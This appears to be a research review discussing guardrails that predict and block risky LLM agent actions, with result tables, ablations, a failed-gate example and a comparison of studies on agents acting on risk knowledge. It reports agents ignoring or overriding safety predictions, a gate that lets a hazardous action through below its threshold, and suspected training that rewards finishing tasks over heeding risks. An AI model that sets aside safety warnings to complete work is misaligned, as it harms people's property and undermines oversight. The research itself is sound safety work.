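A developer can have a predictor check each action and block the dangerous ones, instead of leaving the choice to the agent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three settings. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could consult a predictor about an action and was free to ignore its prediction. In the third, the predictor checked each eligible action before it ran, and a gate sent risky ones back for revision.

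They tested four agents on office-type workflows, which had rules about which tools and information each agent could use, and on household tasks with physical hazards. The agent and the predictor were normally the same model. The table gives a safety score out of 100 for the workflows and, for the household tasks, the percentage that the agent completed with all safety checks passed.

| Agent | Workflows: none | Workflows: optional | Workflows: gate | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: gate |
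| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Even without predictions, the agents completed 78% to 99% of the household tasks, so most of their successes were not confirmed as safe.

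In the workflows, the gate raised every agent's safety score, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But it used more than six times as many tokens, and two agents completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, the gate clearly helped only Gemini. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor there, yet its rate of safe success differed by 5.5 points between the first two settings. Differences of about that size in the household results may therefore be due to chance, or to the mere mention of a predictor.

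When agents could choose whether to request a prediction, they did so in 25% to 47% of the workflows and in at most 16% of the household tasks. In the workflows, they usually changed their next action after receiving a prediction, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven prediction models on recorded sessions. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model detected risky actions. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, for example, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but misses every risk. Several models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, and often missed more when predicting beyond the current action.

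However, the longer forecasts test whether a predictor can predict the agent's next actions as well as their consequences. To judge risk at the third step, it must predict whether the action recorded two steps later breaks a rule. Giving the predictors the full rules for each task could help them catch more risks, which suggests that some errors came from missing information about what was forbidden. One predictor, Qwen-AgentWorld, was built to model how environments respond to agents. When it judged risk directly at each step, the share of risks it caught was comparatively stable. This hints that training on transitions helps, although the seven models differ in many other ways.

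To test whether decisions depended on the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered what the guardrail returned. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score in the workflows from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains don't require meaningful predictions, but the result shows only that this agent's safety did not depend much on the explanation. The guardrail still received the original judgment of whether the action was risky, so it could keep blocking the same actions.

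Reversing the risk judgments as well raised Qwen's safety score to 90.1 and lowered its completion score to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a completion score.

The team then replaced the predictions with the true results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. This barely changed the safety scores of Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's from 72.2 to 82.4, and Gemini also completed slightly more of its work. Gemini became less safe when the explanations were irrelevant or damaged, so at least one agent seems to use the content of the predictions. Violations remained even with true results, partly because checking one action doesn't establish that the whole sequence will be safe.

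The gate can also fail to block an action when the predictor has identified a risk. In one household task, the agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the environment didn't allow that. When the agent proposed the same action again, the predictor identified the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water, and the task failed its safety check.

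### What wider training data could fix

The studies differ in which failures they can detect:

| Study | Prediction failure | Consultation failure | Override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shayegani and colleagues | some examples | some examples | some examples |
| Jones and colleagues | only if the agent acted deliberately | partly, from its reasoning | partly, from its reasoning |
| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | yes, from incident reports | no | no |
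| *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* | yes | not separately from overrides | not separately from consultation failures |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | yes, by asking | yes, from written reasoning | yes, from written reasoning |
| Qian and colleagues | no, the agent tasks had an exact simulator | yes | partly, and only for task success |
| Zhao and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |

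None of these tests varies the training data. Some compare different models, but those models also differ in other ways, such as size and training methods. The experiments that did vary the data, such as Xu's work with failed robot runs, measured whether models predicted outcomes or completed tasks, not whether agents avoided damaging other people's property. So there is no direct evidence that broader coverage makes agents avoid side effects.

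A simple calculation shows how much it could help. Let p be the chance that an agent can predict a given harm, c the chance that it consults the prediction if it has one, and h the chance that it then changes its action. If foresight is its only protection, it avoids the harm with probability

p · c · h.

Suppose p = 0.5, c = 0.4 and h = 0.5. The agent then avoids 10% of harms. Training data that raised p to 1 would double this to 20%, which equals c · h and is the most that better predictions could achieve. Doubling c instead would have the same effect. If p is zero, as it may be for a payroll system that nobody told the agent about, reflection won't help until the agent gets the missing information.

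The value of p probably varies a lot between harms. For dangers that people often write about, such as opening private files to every user, the models mostly seem to know enough already, and better coverage would add little. It would help more with unfamiliar tools and unusual local arrangements, which these benchmarks mostly don't test.

Other changes to the data might improve c and h. Leela's network overrode its own look-ahead in positions that were probably absent from its training, and the reflection method in the early-experience study trained agents to compare outcomes before choosing. In both cases, it matters that training rewards the agent for using a prediction. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training can do the opposite, by favouring models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They describe their evidence as indirect because they had no access to details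 of how the developers trained the models.
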